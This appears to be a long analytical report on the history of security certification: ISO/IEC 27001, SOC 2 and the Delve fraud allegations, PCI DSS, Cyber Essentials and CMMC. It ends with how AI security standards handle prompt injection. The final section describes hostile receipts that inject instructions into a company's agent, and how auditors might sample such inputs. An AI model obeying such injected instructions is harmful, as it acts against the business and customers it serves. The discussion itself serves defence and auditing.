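Excluding the anomalous year, the number of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates grew by about 21% a year between 2020 and 2024. This is probably an overestimate, because the compulsory 2024 count will have included certificates that the voluntary 2020 count missed.

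The new count also has a gap. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, tells certification bodies in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that it will not object if they ignore the upload rule, and warns that uploading may be inadmissible. The international rules for certification bodies forbid them to pass on information about a client without the client's written consent, and the upload sends the data to a company in the United States. DAkkS regards data on ISO/IEC 27001 certificates as particularly sensitive, because a certificate can reveal where a power company or an arms manufacturer keeps its systems. It puts data on certificates for the AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in the same category.

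A buyer may therefore search CertSearch for a German supplier's genuine certificate and find nothing. The buyer should then ask the certification body, which may want a reason for the request. DAkkS lets certification bodies agree with their clients that having the certificate's identification number is a sufficient reason.

Even the 2024 figure is small for a standard that companies have been able to certify against, in one form or another, since 1998. There is one ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for every 15 ISO 9001 certificates. The United States ranks fifth among countries, with only 4,260 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, or 4% of the world total. This is probably partly because American software companies can use SOC 2 instead.

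### Who gets certified, and whether it helps them

For *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001* (2021), Mirtsch, Kinne and Blind used software to search the websites of more than 900,000 German firms and found 2,664 that mentioned the standard. Many of these weren't certified but pointed to a partner that was. Almost half of the certified firms provided information and communications services, and larger and more innovative firms were more likely to be certified. The search would miss certified firms that don't mention the standard online, but firms that get certified to please customers have good reason to mention it.

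These findings fit the idea that customers' requests spread the standard, since IT suppliers hold other companies' data and large firms have the most customers who ask. They also make it hard to tell whether certification helps a firm. Suppose certified firms grow by 12% a year and uncertified ones by 5%. If the certified firms were already growing by 11% a year before they applied, the certificate can explain at most one of the seven points, though a certification body might credit it with all seven. Strong firms can better afford an audit, and they often seek one when a large contract is in sight, so their sales would have risen anyway.

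Researchers can reduce the problem by following the same firms before and after certification and comparing them with similar firms that never applied. This doesn't remove the problem, because the decision to apply may reflect better management or a new customer. A randomised experiment like the one in Gujarat would remove it, but randomly assigning security certificates to software companies would be difficult.

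The bank wants to know whether certified suppliers lose less data, not whether they make more profit. Comparing breaches at certified and uncertified firms can mislead in both directions. Larger firms attract more attackers, and a firm with good monitoring may report more breaches because it discovers ones that a careless firm never notices.

### An accountant's report that buyers used for something else

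SOC 2 grew out of financial auditing. In 1992 the AICPA issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70). Suppose a manufacturer pays an outside company to run its payroll. The manufacturer's auditors need to know that the payroll company's figures are reliable, and so do the auditors of the payroll company's other clients. Under SAS 70, one auditor could examine the payroll company and write a report that all the clients' auditors could use.

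As businesses moved more of their data to outside providers, buyers began to ask for a SAS 70 report as proof of security, although the AICPA hadn't designed it for that. SAS 70 had no set list of security requirements. The provider chose which controls the auditor would examine, so it could get a clean report that didn't cover who had access to customers' data. Some providers advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although an accountant's opinion is not a certification.

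In 2011 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 with separate reports. SOC 1 took over the original purpose, financial reporting. SOC 2 covers what buyers had been trying to find out, under five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The auditor judges a company's controls against published criteria for security and for any of the other subjects the company includes. The company still describes its own system and designs its own controls, but it no longer chooses the criteria.

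The AICPA overhauled the criteria in 2017, and auditors had to use the new version for reports on periods ending on or after 15 December 2018 (CLA, *New SOC 2 Report Framework Addresses Emerging Risks*, 2019). In 2022 the AICPA revised only the accompanying guidance (EY, 2022). A report that Pellworth commissions today therefore uses criteria that the AICPA wrote five years before ChatGPT made large language models common in business software.

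It is much harder to establish when buyers started to expect SOC 2 reports, because no public register like CertSearch lists them and the evidence comes mostly from people who work in the business. In Silver and Lazzarotti's podcast interview *Moving Beyond Checkbox Diligence With SOC Reports*, Eric Ratcliffe, a partner at the audit firm 360 Advanced, says that the reports began almost 30 years ago, changed name about 15 years ago, and have grown very fast over the last three or four years. His first date is off by a few years. He bases his claim about growth on some 3,000 conversations with organisations over 15 to 17 years, which is a lot of experience, though he was also selling audits at the time.

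Sellers of compliance software say much the same, and they have an even clearer commercial interest in saying it. In June 2026 one of them, Scytale, put up billboards during New York's Tech Week and sent out a truck with an illuminated screen. The message, according to *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals* (Constantin, 2026), was that a prospective customer had just asked for SOC 2 and the reader didn't have it. The campaign shows that Scytale expected start-up founders to recognise the situation, but not how many deals they lose this way.

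Spending on such software is the closest thing to hard data. *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, by the investment research firm Sacra, estimates that Vanta, one of the largest sellers, had about $220 million in annual recurring revenue around the time of its 2025 funding round, and that its competitor Drata had $98 million in January 2025. Both companies also sell help with other standards, but revenue on this scale still supports Ratcliffe's impression that SOC 2 has become a routine request.

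| Step | ISO/IEC 27001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First text | 1995 (BS 7799) | 1992 (SAS 70, for financial audits) |
| First text an auditor could use to judge security | 1998 (BS 7799, part 2) | 2011 (SOC 2) |
| Main later step | 2005, international standard | 2017, new criteria |
| Wide use | 44,486 certificates in 2020 | About 2022 onwards |
| Evidence for wide use | Survey counts, with gaps | An auditor's account and software revenue |

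ISO/IEC 27001 took around 22 years to go from its first auditable text to wide use, and SOC 2 took around 11, although "wide use" is a loose idea and the evidence for the two isn't comparable. SOC 2 had some advantages. Accounting firms already had the clients and staff, and buyers were already used to asking for SAS 70. SOC 2 also matured as companies were moving their software to the cloud, when far more suppliers came to hold other people's data.

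### Software that made the reports cheaper

Preparing for either audit used to take months of work in spreadsheets. Someone at Pellworth would ask each manager for a list of who had access to what, take screenshots of security settings, chase colleagues who hadn't finished their training, and write policies from scratch. For a Type II report, Pellworth would need such records for the whole period under review.

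Compliance-automation software takes over much of this work. It connects to the company's cloud provider, staff directory and code store, regularly copies the relevant settings and warns when one changes. It also supplies template policies and a list of tasks, and collects everything in one place for the auditor. At best, this improves the evidence, because a daily record of who could change the production system is better than a screenshot taken the week before the audit.

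The software also made it cheaper to pass an audit, whether or not a company follows its written policies. Only the auditor can then keep it hard to pass without following them, by checking whether a template policy matches what people do. That check is hard to automate.

Commercial ties make it harder for auditors to be strict. Many software sellers recommend auditors to their customers or include an audit in the price. An auditor that gets most of its clients through one software company has to please that company as well as the client. It could survive losing one client over a strict audit, but it would struggle to survive if the software company sent its customers to other auditors. In Gujarat each plant chose only its own auditor, whereas one software seller can steer hundreds of clients at a time.

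Oliver, an accounting commentator reacting to the Delve affair in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, says that the industry has turned SOC 2 into a checkbox exercise. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, similarly criticizes the gap between the report and what happens inside a supplier. Both are opinion pieces, and neither measures how many reports are poor.

### The allegations against Delve

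Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left MIT as students to found Delve, a compliance-automation company, in 2023. It went through the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, reached a valuation of $300 million and promised to make customers compliant within days. In March 2026 an anonymous author who worked for one of its customers accused it of fraud. The accusations are detailed, and Delve denies them. The accounts discussed here include no finding by a court or a regulator.

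According to *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), the affair began when a few hundred customers received an email saying that Delve had left confidential audit reports in a publicly accessible spreadsheet. DeepDelver and people at other customers then compared notes. Their central allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, before any independent review, and that the audit firms signed them. The article also says that more than 99% of Delve's customers in the preceding six months used the same two audit firms, which Delve presented as American but which did their work in India behind American shell companies. According to Sacra, the allegations involve 493 nearly identical SOC 2 reports.

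The article also describes the author's experience as a customer. The platform allegedly offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, ten standard risks in place of a risk assessment, and three invented security incidents that a customer could accept as a completed exercise. A public page listed the customer's security measures before the customer had done any work. Delve's salespeople allegedly said that no customer had ever failed an audit, and if that was true, a buyer could learn nothing from a passed audit.

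According to the author, Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, then came down to $6,000 when the customer mentioned a competitor. It also added ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the customer's systems. Spending the whole $6,000 on the penetration test would have paid $30 an hour for skilled work and left nothing for the two audits. The author says only an automated scan took place. A bank rarely sees what a supplier paid for its report, but a price far below the cost of the work is a warning, as it was in Gujarat.

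Delve's founders replied in a video on 3 April. They called the articles "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context. Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways".

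The author has first-hand knowledge of the sales call, the price and the ready-made forms, but the claims about how the audit firms worked rest on leaked documents and inference, and Delve says that someone manipulated the evidence. Oliver had not verified the allegations but found them specific enough to take seriously. The author also admits that their own company adopted policies it knew to be false, because it had no time to rewrite them, and then closed deals with the help of the misleading security page. This admission is embarrassing, which makes the account more credible. If the account is right, a hollow report was as useful to a customer in a hurry as to the company that sold it.

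Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, says that the allegations probably don't describe the norm but that there is no way to tell. Besides checking a report's scope and dates, it advises buyers to look for conflicts of interest behind the auditor and to question a record of zero incidents across dozens of organisations. A large buyer can also compare its suppliers' reports. If two unrelated companies have word-for-word the same tests and results, somebody probably copied them.

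*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, points out that if certifications are flawed, legal liability may fall on the companies that relied on them. Sacra expects the affair to help established sellers, as Delve's customers redo their audits and buyers become warier of cheap, fast reports. That shift would partly correct the problem, but it would reward familiar names, and TRUSTe's seal showed that a familiar name can also be unreliable.

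### What the AICPA proposes to change

In October 2026 the AICPA opened a consultation on new SOC 2 criteria. The proposal would merge overlapping criteria, drop some that companies no longer need and add requirements where the AICPA sees gaps, according to Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. It would also add points of focus on AI, covering AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, the handling of training data, the disclosure of AI-generated output and the risks of automated decisions.

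For Pellworth, this would bring the hostile receipt and the poisoned support messages into the auditor's guidance, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone tests for them. A point of focus is a consideration listed under a criterion to help companies and auditors judge whether controls are good enough, and a company can meet the criterion without addressing every point. The bank would still have to read the auditor's tests to see whether any involved the agent. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA is separately piloting an assurance offering for AI systems with the company behind AIUC-1.

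A second consultation, on the criteria for describing a company's system in a SOC 2 report, followed in November (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Readers rely on this description to learn what the auditor examined. If Pellworth's description barely mentions the rented model, the bank may not realise that a large part of the agent lies outside the audit.

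The proposal most relevant to fabricated evidence would change the auditors' own professional rules. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board published drafts in February and March 2026 that would make auditors look harder at whether the information they receive is relevant and reliable, and consider signs of fraud. Bright Defense, which sells SOC 2 preparation, reports in *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) that the board was working through 23 responses in August. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the AICPA intends to change who chooses and pays the auditor.

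The new criteria are open for comment until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves them, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although auditors may adopt them earlier. A Type II report that covers the whole of 2028 would then reach the bank in early 2029. The stricter rules on evidence would apply only to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029.

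## What happened when security certification was made compulsory

ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 took a decade or two to spread because they depended on customers asking for them. A government or a powerful industry body can try to speed up adoption by refusing to do business with anyone who lacks a certificate. The American government has tried this with computer products and defence suppliers, the British government with some of its contractors, and the card networks with shops and payment processors.

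### The Orange Book and the Common Criteria

In August 1983 the US Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. It graded computer systems from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system had to require individual logins and record what each user did. For an A1 grade, the vendor had to show mathematically that the design enforced a stated security policy. Government evaluators charged nothing, so vendors paid only for their own documents and staff time, though these were expensive for the higher grades.

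At first, nobody had to buy a graded system. In 1987 a national policy gave federal agencies five years to reach the C2 grade on any shared system where not every user was authorized to see all the classified or sensitive information. Officials called this "C2 by '92". The deadline came nine years after the Orange Book, and agencies that missed it faced few consequences.

One problem was that evaluation took longer than the products stayed on sale. Microsoft released Windows NT 3.5 in September 1994, and it got its C2 rating in July 1995, when Microsoft was already selling version 3.51. The rating covered only a computer with no network connection. Windows NT 4.0 came out in 1996 and got its rating in December 1999, weeks before Windows 2000 went on sale. An agency that bought only rated versions would always have been behind the current release. Vendors who sought higher ratings took a bigger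 risk. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s on a secure system designed for an A1 rating, then cancelled it in 1990, largely for commercial reasons, before selling a copy.

The United States, Canada and several European countries then merged their separate criteria into the Common Criteria. Version 1 appeared in January 1996, and ISO adopted a later version in 1999 as ISO/IEC 15408. Vendors now hired commercial laboratories, which government bodies approved and supervised, and the member countries agreed to recognise one another's certificates. The vendor wrote a document stating which security functions the laboratory would evaluate and which threats those functions were meant to resist. The laboratory examined the evidence at one of seven levels, EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level meant a more thorough examination, but not necessarily a product with stronger protection.

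A US policy issued in January 2000 required agencies that ran national security systems to buy only evaluated products for security functions from July 2002, though they could ask for a deferral. The requirement took effect six and a half years after version 1 of the Common Criteria was published. Some vendors had reported spending $1 million or more on evaluations roughly equal to EAL4, the highest level that other member countries had to recognise at the time.

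Evidence that the spending improved security is hard to find. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2006 that officials had no performance measures for the American scheme and had difficulty documenting whether it worked. The GAO also found that agencies couldn't always get evaluated products that met their needs, and that the scheme was losing the government staff who checked the laboratories' work.

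Windows 2000 shows how little a buyer could learn from a pass. It received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002, and in August 2003 the Blaster worm infected it and other versions through a flaw in Windows. The evaluators hadn't necessarily made a mistake, because they had assessed the system against a profile that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual attempts to break in. Computers on the open internet face much more serious threats.

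The American scheme later replaced the general levels with specific requirements for each type of product, such as firewalls, and limited evaluations to about six months. Even six months would be long for Pellworth, because the developer of its rented model could update the model several times while a laboratory was testing the first version.

### Card networks that could charge for delay

The card networks had much more power over shops than the Pentagon had over what federal agencies bought, because a shop that can't take cards loses sales at once. Visa had run a security programme since 2001, and in December 2004 the networks merged their separate rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its twelve main requirements include running a firewall, encrypting card numbers sent over public networks and restricting who can see them. Merchants with more than six million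 Visa transactions a year need an on-site assessment every year, normally by an outside firm that the industry has approved. Most smaller merchants fill in a questionnaire.

The first deadline for large merchants was 30 June 2005, six months after the standard appeared, and most of them missed it. By Visa's count, about a third of the largest American merchants had shown that they complied by the end of 2006. Visa issued $3.4 million in fines in 2005 and $4.6 million in 2006, which is very little across a whole industry.

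In December 2006 Visa offered $20 million in rewards for compliance and announced fines of $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that hadn't proved compliance by the end of September 2007. Visa has no contract with merchants, so it fined their banks, which could usually pass on the cost. By the end of 2007, three years after the standard appeared, more than three-quarters of the largest merchants had complied.

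The fines alone may not explain the change. The top rate was $300,000 a year per merchant. According to a 2010 Ponemon Institute survey of assessors, a large merchant's yearly assessment cost about $225,000 on average, before any spending on missing controls, so a merchant with a lot to fix could have saved money by paying the fine. But Visa also made its lowest transaction fees conditional on compliance. A retailer that takes $10 billion a year by card would pay an extra $5 million a year if it lost a discount of 0.05 percentage points, which would easily justify the cost of the assessment.

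Many merchants that passed their yearly assessment didn't stay compliant. Verizon, which sells PCI assessments, publishes the share of organisations that still met every requirement when its assessors checked them between yearly validations. That share fell from 55% in 2016 to 28% in 2019, then rose to 43% in 2020. Verizon benefits from showing that its customers need more help, but the low figures are plausible because there are so many requirements. If a company meets each of 200 requirements on 99.7% of days, and lapses occur independently, it meets all 200 on only 55% of days.

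### Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for American shops and restaurants, passed its PCI assessment in April 2008. In January 2009 it announced that intruders had planted software on its network to copy card numbers as they passed through. Prosecutors said more than 130 million numbers were stolen from Heartland and several other companies. The attackers had got into Heartland's corporate network in late 2007, so they were already inside when it passed the assessment. They took several more months to reach its payment systems.

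The retailer Target passed its security assessment in September 2013. Between late November and mid-December, thieves copied about 40 million card numbers from its tills. They had got into its network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Target's chief executive pointed out that the company was certified at the time.

The card industry replied that neither company had been compliant when it was breached. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant processors in March 2009, and a Visa executive said that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of a breach. Heartland's chief executive blamed the assessors, who had told him year after year that the company was in good shape. Two banks sued Trustwave, the security firm they believed had assessed Target, but they soon dropped the suit.

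Some evidence supports the industry's side. In a confidential review for Target, which the journalist Brian Krebs described in 2015, Verizon found weak passwords and little to stop an intruder from moving from one part of the network to the tills. Verizon's yearly figures also show how quickly companies fall out of compliance.

Even if every breached company were found to be out of compliance, this would not show that compliance protects against breaches, because breached and unbreached companies are judged differently. After a breach, specialists spend weeks looking for a failure that they know is there, while a yearly assessor samples a working system for a client who hopes to pass. If both groups were judged in the same way, an unbroken record of non-compliant victims would be strong evidence that compliance protects. For example, if half of all assessed companies were out of compliance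 on a given day and breaches struck at random, the chance that ten breached companies in a row were out of compliance would be 1 in 1,024. But if every breached company loses its compliant status afterwards, the recorded breach rate among compliant companies is zero whether or not the standard works.

The reply also doesn't help anyone who has to rely on the certificate. In the summer of 2008, Heartland's customers could see that it had passed, but they could not know that a later investigation would overturn the result.

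### A cheap certificate for British suppliers

The British government asked for much less. It launched Cyber Essentials in June 2014 to stop the most common attacks from the internet. The scheme covers firewalls, secure settings, access control, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. The basic certificate costs a few hundred pounds. A company answers a questionnaire, a senior person signs it, and a certification body reviews the answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds hands-on tests.

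From 1 October 2014, suppliers bidding for central government contracts that involved personal information or certain IT services had to show they met the requirements. The rule took effect less than four months after the launch, the shortest gap of the four cases. The government could move so fast because the controls were familiar, the check was light and the rule covered only a small part of the economy.

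The certificate hasn't spread far beyond those contracts. Certification bodies issue tens of thousands of certificates a year, in a country with about 1.4 million businesses with employees. In the government's yearly survey of cyber breaches, only about 3% of businesses say they hold one.

The evidence on security is more encouraging than for the other cases, but still weak. In 2015, Lancaster University researchers sampled known weaknesses that an attacker could exploit from the internet with ready-made tools, and judged that the five controls would deal with the great majority. In the official impact evaluation, published in 2024, around four in five certified organisations were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. However, these organisations had paid for the certificate, and the survey measured their confidence, not how often attackers got in.

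The government reports that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. As with ISO/IEC 27001, certified firms may have been more careful to begin with, so certification may explain only part of the difference.

Pellworth could probably get the basic certificate within weeks if it already installs updates promptly. The certificate would cover its laptops and servers, but not the agent's behaviour.

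### CMMC: seven years to a suspended deadline

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a programme of the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It concerns suppliers that hold controlled unclassified information, which is non-secret government information that agencies must still protect, such as the drawings for an aircraft part.

The security requirements are older than the programme. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the department has required contractors to apply 110 security requirements to this information since 2016. For years it largely took their word that they did. Its inspector general found in 2019 that contractors applied the requirements inconsistently. A 2022 review of ten research contractors found all ten in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial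 Base* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

CMMC was meant to verify contractors' security by inspection instead of taking their word for it. The dates below come from GAO, CSIS and the MeriTalk news report *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The department announces CMMC, and Congress orders a common security framework for defence suppliers |
| 2020 | The department sets up the programme with five levels |
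| November 2021 | It announces a simpler version with three levels and more self-assessment |
| October 2024 | It completes the rule that establishes the new version |
| 10 November 2025 | Phase 1 begins, with self-assessments |
| 13 July 2026 | The department suspends Phase 2 |
| 10 November 2026 | Planned start of Phase 2, with outside assessments |

Level 1 covers the least sensitive contract information, and suppliers assess themselves against 15 requirements every year. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information and uses the 110 requirements. Some Level 2 suppliers may assess themselves, but those with defence-related information need an outside assessment every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most critical information, and the government does the assessment.

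The department explained in the Federal Register (2024) that, under the rule, contracting officers would not award or extend a contract if the supplier lacked a passing result. Suppliers began to face this condition six years after the announcement, but most could meet it by assessing themselves. The outside assessments, which were the point of the programme, were due a year later.

The Department of War (2026) announced in July that it was suspending Phase 2 immediately and reviewing the whole programme, so the phase did not begin in November 2026. Contracting officers were told in a memo of 3 September to remove requirements for outside assessments, and the pause was still in force when small suppliers testified to a House subcommittee on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

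### Too few assessors

The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity" when she explained the suspension, MeriTalk reported. A few months earlier, in December 2025, there were 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 could lead a team, according to GAO. The department buys from about 200,000 companies, or more than 2,000 for each assessment organisation.

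That ratio overstates the shortage, because many suppliers need only Level 1. If a third of the 200,000 need an outside assessment, roughly the share the department expected when it wrote the rule, that makes about 67,000 assessments every three years, or 22,000 a year. If each assessment takes two assessors two weeks, 633 assessors working 48 weeks a year without a gap can complete about 7,600 a year, a third of what the programme would need. The phased start would have spread out the early demand, but not enough to close the gap.

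An assessment organisation must itself pass a Level 2 assessment by government assessors before The Cyber AB, the programme's accreditation body, authorises it. When GAO counted, 14 organisations had passed and were waiting for authorisation, and another 14 were waiting to be assessed. This requirement is stricter than the checks most private schemes impose on their auditors, and it slows growth in the number of assessment organisations.

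Assessors also have a financial reason to delay training. Those who train years before the deadline have few clients, and every postponement makes the training look like a worse investment. The department postponed outside assessments partly because there were too few assessors, but doing so removed the main incentive to become one.

GAO faulted the department for having no documented plan for a shortage. Officials had said that the department could not control such factors, and that senior officials could waive the assessment requirement if necessary. GAO objected that frequent waivers would undermine the programme's purpose, and the department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for outside factors.

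The department's own buyers weren't ready either. Programme officials wanted 70% of the relevant acquisition staff, about 113,000 people, to complete an introductory course within a year of the start. By September 2025, two months before Phase 1, 267 had done so. These staff decide which level a contract needs, and a buyer who is unsure has good reason to pick the stricter one.

The standard also changed during the delays. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the 110 requirements, published a new revision in May 2024, but the programme still uses the 2020 revision. Officials of the accreditation and training bodies told GAO that updating the training and examinations could take up to a year after the department settles its rules.

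### What an assessment costs, and what it reveals

The main official reason for the suspension was the cost to small companies, which make up about three-quarters of the department's suppliers. Estimates of that cost vary widely. According to CSIS, the department estimated that an initial Level 2 assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, with about $31,000 going to the assessment organisation and the rest covering the company's own preparation and staff time. The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency for small companies, estimated the total at up to about $594,000. Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company SmartCert, told the November hearing that he had been quoted just under $200,000, or about $40,000 per employee.

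The department's estimate left out the cost of implementing the 110 requirements, since contractors should already have met them, but the SBA's included it. Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026) gives a similar SBA figure, $600,000, as the cost of an outside assessment, which is the confusion CSIS warns about. Most of the nearly half-million-dollar gap between the two estimates would be the cost of meeting requirements already in the contract.

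If small companies face bills of that size, many of them have told the government they meet requirements that they don't. This strengthens the case for independent assessment, even though the department cited the size of the bills as a reason to suspend it. The cost is still a problem, because a company with fixed-price contracts has to recover the money through future bids, and one seeking its first defence contract may have to spend it before it can compete.

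Some of the cost comes from applying the rules to companies that don't need them. CSIS reports that large contractors have increasingly demanded Level 2 from subcontractors whose work doesn't involve controlled information, in case it does later. The department also marks too much information as controlled. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer in Georgia, testified that her company can't strip the sensitive parts out of an engineering drawing and still give a heat-treatment firm what it needs. When a drawing is marked too broadly, that firm needs the same protection as the company that designed the part.

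The department knew about the burden from the start. Chvotkin told Washington Technology that officials had decided the need for protection outweighed it, but that "maybe the math is flipping" now. The delays also raised the cost for some companies. DefenseScoop reports that some suppliers put off preparing because of misconceptions about CMMC and the years the program took to begin.

### After the suspension

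The review was supposed to take 60 days, and Davies promised to publish the result, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). She later said the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for industry comments, DefenseScoop reported. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the task force had set out short- and medium-term steps.

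*CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the security company Hive Systems, summarises Federal News Network's reporting on the responses. Internal summaries covered 997 responses, 509 of them from defence suppliers. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information needs protection. Some complained about the price of outside assessments, but this was one expense among several. The task force's options include clearer marking, more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and a narrower restart of Phase 2. The department hadn't approved any of them. Hive Systems sells CMMC services, so it has an interest in suppliers continuing to work on compliance, but the post acknowledges that there is no new deadline.

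The Cyber AB, whose work depends largely on outside assessments, told the department that there is "absolutely no substitute" for them. It also supported reducing unnecessary cost, duplicated paperwork and inconsistent interpretations of the requirements.

 It also supported cutting unnecessary cost, duplicated paperwork and inconsistent interpretations of the requirements.

Many suppliers carried on despite the pause in Phase 2. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by Redspin, a company that carries out CMMC assessments, in which 78.2% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it. Another 21.9% had delayed or slowed down. Redspin profits from certification, and companies that take part in such a survey probably care more about the subject than most. Its figures on large contractors are more informative because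 they suggest that these companies are now setting the deadlines. Only 23.3% of large contractors were relaxing their demands on subcontractors, and 39.5% were still deciding. The requirement began with the government but now depends partly on customers' requests, as SOC 2 does.

Suppliers still had to protect the information during the suspension. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review* stresses that the suspension changed only how and when outsiders would check the 110 requirements. The government can also pursue a supplier that falsely claims to meet them. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced that two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, would pay $13 million to settle such allegations, according to Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026). The government alleged that they had used a cloud service without checking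 its security, left out required controls and failed to submit required assessments. A whistleblower started the case.

Penalties like this make a false self-assessment more expensive, but a small supplier would probably pay far less than $13 million. Without an outside assessment, the government also depends on someone inside the company to report the falsehood.

CMMC has no record yet on whether it prevents breaches, because outside assessments have never been a general condition of defence contracts.

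### The delays compared

The two quick cases were PCI DSS, which followed an existing Visa security programme, and Cyber Essentials, which required only a questionnaire from most suppliers. The Orange Book, the Common Criteria and CMMC each needed a new group of evaluators or assessors before a deadline could have much effect. The table shows the time from each scheme's publication or announcement to the first date it bound anyone.

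| Case | Announcement to enforcement | Wide compliance | What moved adoption | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, then Common Criteria | 9 years (1983 to 1992), then 6.5 years (1996 to 2002) | Never clearly reached | Federal purchasing rules | Evaluations outlasted the products, agencies could avoid the rules, and nobody measured the effect on security |
| PCI DSS | 6 months (December 2004 to June 2005), but almost 3 years to heavy fines | End of 2007, among the largest US merchants | Fines and cheaper transaction fees | Companies lapsed between yearly assessments, and Heartland and Target were breached after passing |
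| Cyber Essentials | 4 months (June to October 2014) | Not reached, with about 3% of businesses certified | Government contracts and a low price | Little spread beyond the contracts that required it |
| CMMC | 6 years to self-assessment (2019 to 2025), and more than 7 without compulsory outside assessment | Not reached | Fear of losing contracts, and demands from large contractors | Too few assessors, high costs for small suppliers and repeated postponement |

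## How AI security standards are written

Under CMMC, the US Department of Defense spent seven years trying to check compliance with 110 security requirements that already existed. Standards bodies are still writing the requirements for AI security, and agreed ways of testing compliance with them are further behind.

### From a new attack to an audit

It takes five stages to turn knowledge of an attack into something an auditor can test. Somebody adds the attack to a list of known threats. Experts write guidance on how to detect it and limit the damage. A standards body turns the guidance into requirements. A test method then specifies how to check each requirement and what result counts as a pass. Finally, rules for auditors set out the qualifications they need, how much they have to test and what they must report.

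The five layers in Agarwal and Nene are similar but start with a law. Security standards usually start with an attack, because researchers tend to learn of one long before lawmakers do. Some kinds of AI already have test methods, such as the procedures for image-recognition services in a 2023 standard that Agarwal and Nene mention. A tester can label a set of pictures in advance and count the errors. Pellworth's agent is harder to test because nobody can list in advance everything a malicious receipt might cause it to do.

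Prompt injection went through the early stages quickly. The programmer Simon Willison named it in September 2022. The next year OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, ranked it first on its list for applications built on large language models. In November 2023 British and American cybersecurity agencies mentioned it in joint guidelines on building secure AI systems.

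Progress slowed at the requirements stage. In December 2025 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2025) published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI. Its introduction lists indirect prompt injection, which is hidden in a document such as the receipt, among the risks that set AI apart from other software, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it. The provision on analysing threats lists data poisoning and two attacks that extract information about training data. To cover prompt injection, an auditor would have to use broader provisions. One requires developers and operators to design AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Another limits the system's permissions on other systems to those it needs.

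If Pellworth's auditor takes "withstand" literally, every agent fails, because no known defence stops every injected instruction. If the auditor accepts any reasonable effort, a simple filter might be enough to pass.

A test method would settle this, and ETSI has been writing one, TS 104 216. It was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the British technology trade association techUK. Suppose Pellworth's agent obeys one in 100 hostile receipts. An auditor who sends 20 hostile receipts has an 82% chance of seeing no failure, while one who sends 300 has a 5% chance. Both could truthfully report that they had tested the agent for prompt injection. A useful method would have to specify the number and kinds of receipts and the failure rate that a buyer can accept.

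The standard would also have to specify how long a result stays valid, since the developer of the rented model may update it the following week. ETSI (2026) argues that one-time audits are no longer enough for systems that keep changing, and has published a specification, TS 104 008, for ongoing automated checks. The specification describes a general procedure, so someone still has to decide which receipts to send.

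The rules for AI auditors can't go much further until there is an agreed test for prompt injection. The existing rules, in ISO/IEC 42006, apply only to management-system audits, and an accreditation body would struggle to judge whether an auditor can competently run a test that nobody has agreed on. Work on prompt injection in the public standards has therefore stalled, with a loosely worded requirement and no test method. Private schemes such as AIUC-1 avoid this delay by writing requirements and tests together.

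### Standards written by committee

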